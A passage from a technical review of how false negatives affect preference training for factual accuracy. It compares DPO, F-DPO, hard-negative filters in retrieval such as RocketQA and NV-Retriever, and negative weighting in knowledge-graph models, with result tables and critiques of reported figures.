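Here $N$ is the number of pairs and $p$ is the share whose rejected response is wrong. The weight is about 0.5 for QuALITY and 0.17 for the changing facts. The calculation assumes that the difference in style is the same in every pair.

The QuALITY gain is less secure than it appears in the table. The 59.17% is the score of the best checkpoint from one run, chosen using the test questions. The final models from three runs averaged 56.83%, only 0.6 points above the starting model. The gain on the changing facts is much larger, at almost ten points, but it comes from a single run.

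Results for other models on the changing facts suggest that false negatives caused much of the damage from standard DPO.

| Model | Rejected responses that were wrong | Accuracy before DPO | After standard DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 84.4% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 88.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 68.4% | 67.3% |

Qwen and Llama had similar shares of wrong responses, yet Qwen lost more than twice as much accuracy, so that share does not fully explain the loss. Gemma's figure is also odd, because the model answered 68.4% of the test questions correctly, but 73.4% of its rejected responses counted as wrong. The two checks used different instructions, which may explain part of the gap.

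The risk of rejecting correct answers should be smaller when the model starts out knowing little. In *PretrainRL*, Qwen3-4B answered only 13% of PopQA questions correctly before training, so most of its other answers were probably errors. But as a model learns, more of its answers become correct, so a method that keeps collecting new negatives has to check them more carefully.

### Swapping mislabelled pairs

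A preference pair can also have its labels the wrong way round. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, give the example of annotators who prefer a confident statement that Sydney is the capital of Australia to the plain answer "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, swaps such pairs and adds a margin to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(m-\lambda\,\Delta h)\big), \qquad \Delta h = h_l - h_w$$

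where

- $m$ is the change in the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities since the start of training, written $g_\theta - g_{\text{ref}}$ in the DPO loss;
- $h_w$ and $h_l$ are 1 if the preferred or rejected response contains a factual error, and 0 if it doesn't;
- $\lambda$ is the size of the margin.

After the swap, $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected response is wrong, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. Chaduvula and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 100 and recommend 100.

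This margin is very large. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\lambda$ at 100, the weight of an update starts near its maximum, rather than at half as in standard DPO, and falls to half only when the odds of the preferred response relative to the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^{100}$. For short answers such as Florence and Rome, the penalty would almost never fade. This is the opposite of Mouiche and Bahi's gate, and it removes most of the protection that the fading weight gives in standard DPO.

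The training data came from about 80,000 existing preference pairs. GPT-4o-mini labelled each response as factual or not, and a language model wrote extra wrong responses by inserting errors into correct ones. The final set had 45,000 pairs, and in 20,000 of them the preferred response was factual and the rejected one was wrong. The table gives the share of responses to held-out prompts that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

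| Model | Before | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO beat standard DPO for every model, but Gemma-2-2B did worse after F-DPO than before training, which contradicts the paper's claim that the method consistently improves on the base models. GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores, so the models may partly have learned which answers it accepts. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 prompts, the differences were small, and Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 50.0% to 58.5%.

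Chaduvula and colleagues also tested the swap and the margin separately in five models. The average rate was 20.0% with standard DPO, 16.3% with only the swap, 13.1% with only the margin and 7.9% with both. If the margin formula applied unchanged to unswapped pairs, $\Delta h$ would be −1 for the mislabelled ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, their weight would then be close to zero, so using only the margin would have been almost the same as discarding them. In that case, swapping the mislabelled pairs worked better than discarding them.

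F-DPO wouldn't solve the main problem with self-generated negatives, which is that some of them are correct. A preferred answer from a reliable answer key is seldom wrong, so F-DPO would have few pairs to swap. If the preferred answer is "Florence" and the rejected one is "Firenze", both are correct, so $\Delta h$ is 0 and F-DPO penalises "Firenze" just as standard DPO does.

### Tested thresholds in search

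The most systematic tests of thresholds come from search engines, but they are only an analogy because the models score how relevant a passage is to a question and don't generate answers. Their training uses passages labelled relevant and hard negatives, which are passages that score highly but have no such label. Search training usually discards candidates above the cut-off because they are probably relevant, whereas factual training uses only the answers above it as negatives.

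Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020) showed in *RocketQA* why a maximum is needed. They used MS MARCO, which has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 passages labelled relevant per question. They read the top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 questions and found that about 70% were relevant. For a question about how many kilohertz are in a megahertz, the second-ranked passage contained the answer but had no label.

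Training on hard negatives without a filter lowered the mean reciprocal rank over the top ten results from 33.32 to 26.03, on a scale of 0 to 100. Qu and colleagues then used a more accurate model, which reads the question and passage together, and kept only the candidates it scored below 0.1. This raised the mean reciprocal rank to 36.38.

Unfiltered negatives don't always do harm. *Condenser* (2021) found that they improved its models, and suggests that its own retriever had supplied better ones.

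*NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) compared several filters. It expressed the maximum as a fixed score, a distance below the labelled passage's score, or a share of that score, and varied each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. For the share, it also tried 0.98 and 1.05. The table shows ranking quality (nDCG@10, from 0 to 100) at the best setting for the small model. The first two columns of results use three datasets and the last uses fifteen, so scores are comparable only within a column.

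| Candidates discarded | Small model | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, larger training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.07 | 62.14 | 51.44 |
| The ten highest-ranked | 56.95 | 63.42 | 54.66 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 57.59 | 61.84 | 55.81 |
| Scores above the labelled passage's score minus 0.05 | 58.35 | 64.57 | 59.77 |
| Scores above 95% of the labelled passage's score | 58.56 | 64.79 | 60.55 |

The fixed maximum of 0.7 helped the small model but did slightly worse than no filter when Mistral-7B trained on the same data. The relative limits worked in all three cases. Moreira and colleagues picked the settings using the same three datasets they report for the small model, but the results on fifteen datasets make this an unlikely explanation for the relative limits' advantage.

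Even the best filters left many false negatives. According to a language-model judge, 38.8% of the unfiltered negatives for Natural Questions and 47% of those for Stack Exchange were relevant. The relative limits reduced the number of these false negatives by 57% and 50% respectively, leaving roughly 17% and 24%.

Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, criticise the 95% rule for ignoring differences between questions. They used GPT-4o-mini to look for relevant passages among the negatives and GPT-4o to recheck any it found. They write that up to 56% of MS MARCO's training examples contain a false negative, but the paper's counts, 326,301 out of 485,823, give 67%.

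Discarding the false negatives raised a small model's average score on 16 datasets from 50.8 to 51.1, while relabelling them as relevant raised it to 51.5. For Qwen2.5-7B, discarding them lowered the score from 50.4 to 50.2, and relabelling them raised it to 51.8. As in Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, relabelling a correct "negative" as a positive example helped more than discarding it. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) still uses the simpler rule, the 95% limit, when training models to search images of pages.

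### Weighting negatives in knowledge graphs

Models that fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a database of fact triples, are a closer analogy because their negatives are wrong objects or subjects. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *RotatE*, replaced the cut-off with a weight for each negative that depends on the model's current score:

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(\alpha s_j)}{\sum_i \exp(\alpha s_i)}$$

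Here $s_j$ is the score of negative $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. Sun and colleagues introduced the weights because many randomly chosen negatives become obviously false during training, so the model learns nothing from them. They tried 0.5 and 1.0 for $\alpha$.

Their scores are based on distances between vectors, but the same formula could use a language model's log-probabilities. Applied to the five wrong answers for Arno, it gives these weights:

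| $\alpha$ | Rome | Milan | Turin | Pisa | Genoa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

For the violinist, the sixteen cities would get equal weights. The rule therefore concentrates on Rome and Milan but still gives the violinist some negatives. When $\alpha$ is 1, the weights are also proportional to the answers' probabilities, and penalizing all the wrong answers in that proportion causes no squeezing on average.

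But weighting makes false negatives more harmful. For the guitarist, the false negative "rock" would get the largest weight. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) notes that negative sampling can produce false negatives in knowledge graphs too.

Qiao, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Knowledge Graph Completion with Generative Hard Negative Mining*, used negatives that were closer to self-generated. They trained one model to generate missing objects, sampled its answers, removed the correct one, and used ten of the rest as negatives for another model. One of their examples is about the occupation of someone called Chara, and the candidates include singer, lyricist and writer. One person could easily be all three, so removing a single correct answer may leave others among the negatives.

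On WN18RR, a dataset of relations between word meanings, the generated negatives gave a mean reciprocal rank of 67.8 out of 100. A comparable model that used only the answers to other training questions as negatives reached 67.1. Using the ten objects closest to the correct answer, out of a random 500, as negatives gave 66.7, although these should have been the hardest to distinguish from the correct answer. Qiao and colleagues attribute this result to a lack of variety. False negatives could also have contributed, since the objects most similar to a correct answer are the most likely to be correct too.

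### When the model ranks the truth 29th

Applying the 95% rule to factual training would remove the errors that the training is meant to correct. In search, a passage that scores higher than the labelled one is often another relevant passage. But with popularity bias, the answers ranked above the correct one include the popular errors.

For Arno, the limit would be 0.019, which is 95% of Florence's probability. It would discard Rome and Milan and keep Turin, Pisa and Genoa. DPO would then train the model to prefer Florence to cities that it hardly ever names, and Rome would lose little probability. In *PretrainRL*'s example about Yungay, the correct answer ranked 29th out of 50. A limit below its score would discard all 28 answers above it and leave only negatives less probable than the correct answer.

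The rule also gives a different limit when applied to log-probabilities instead of probabilities. Log-probabilities are negative, so multiplying one by 0.95 raises it. Florence's log-probability is −3.91, and 95% of that is −3.72, which corresponds to a probability of 0.024. The limit would then be above the correct answer, and it would still exclude Rome and Milan.

A ranking from a stronger model would help only if that model didn't share the bias. If it also preferred Rome, the filter would treat Rome as correct. The upper limit therefore has to come from checking the facts against source documents or a list of all the valid answers, while the model's own probabilities serve only to find likely errors. Accepting different wordings, as the judge used by Yang and colleagues did, is only part of that check. Yungay, a town in Peru, is the capital of both Yungay Province and Yungay District,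 so an answer key that listed only the province would cause the district to be marked wrong.
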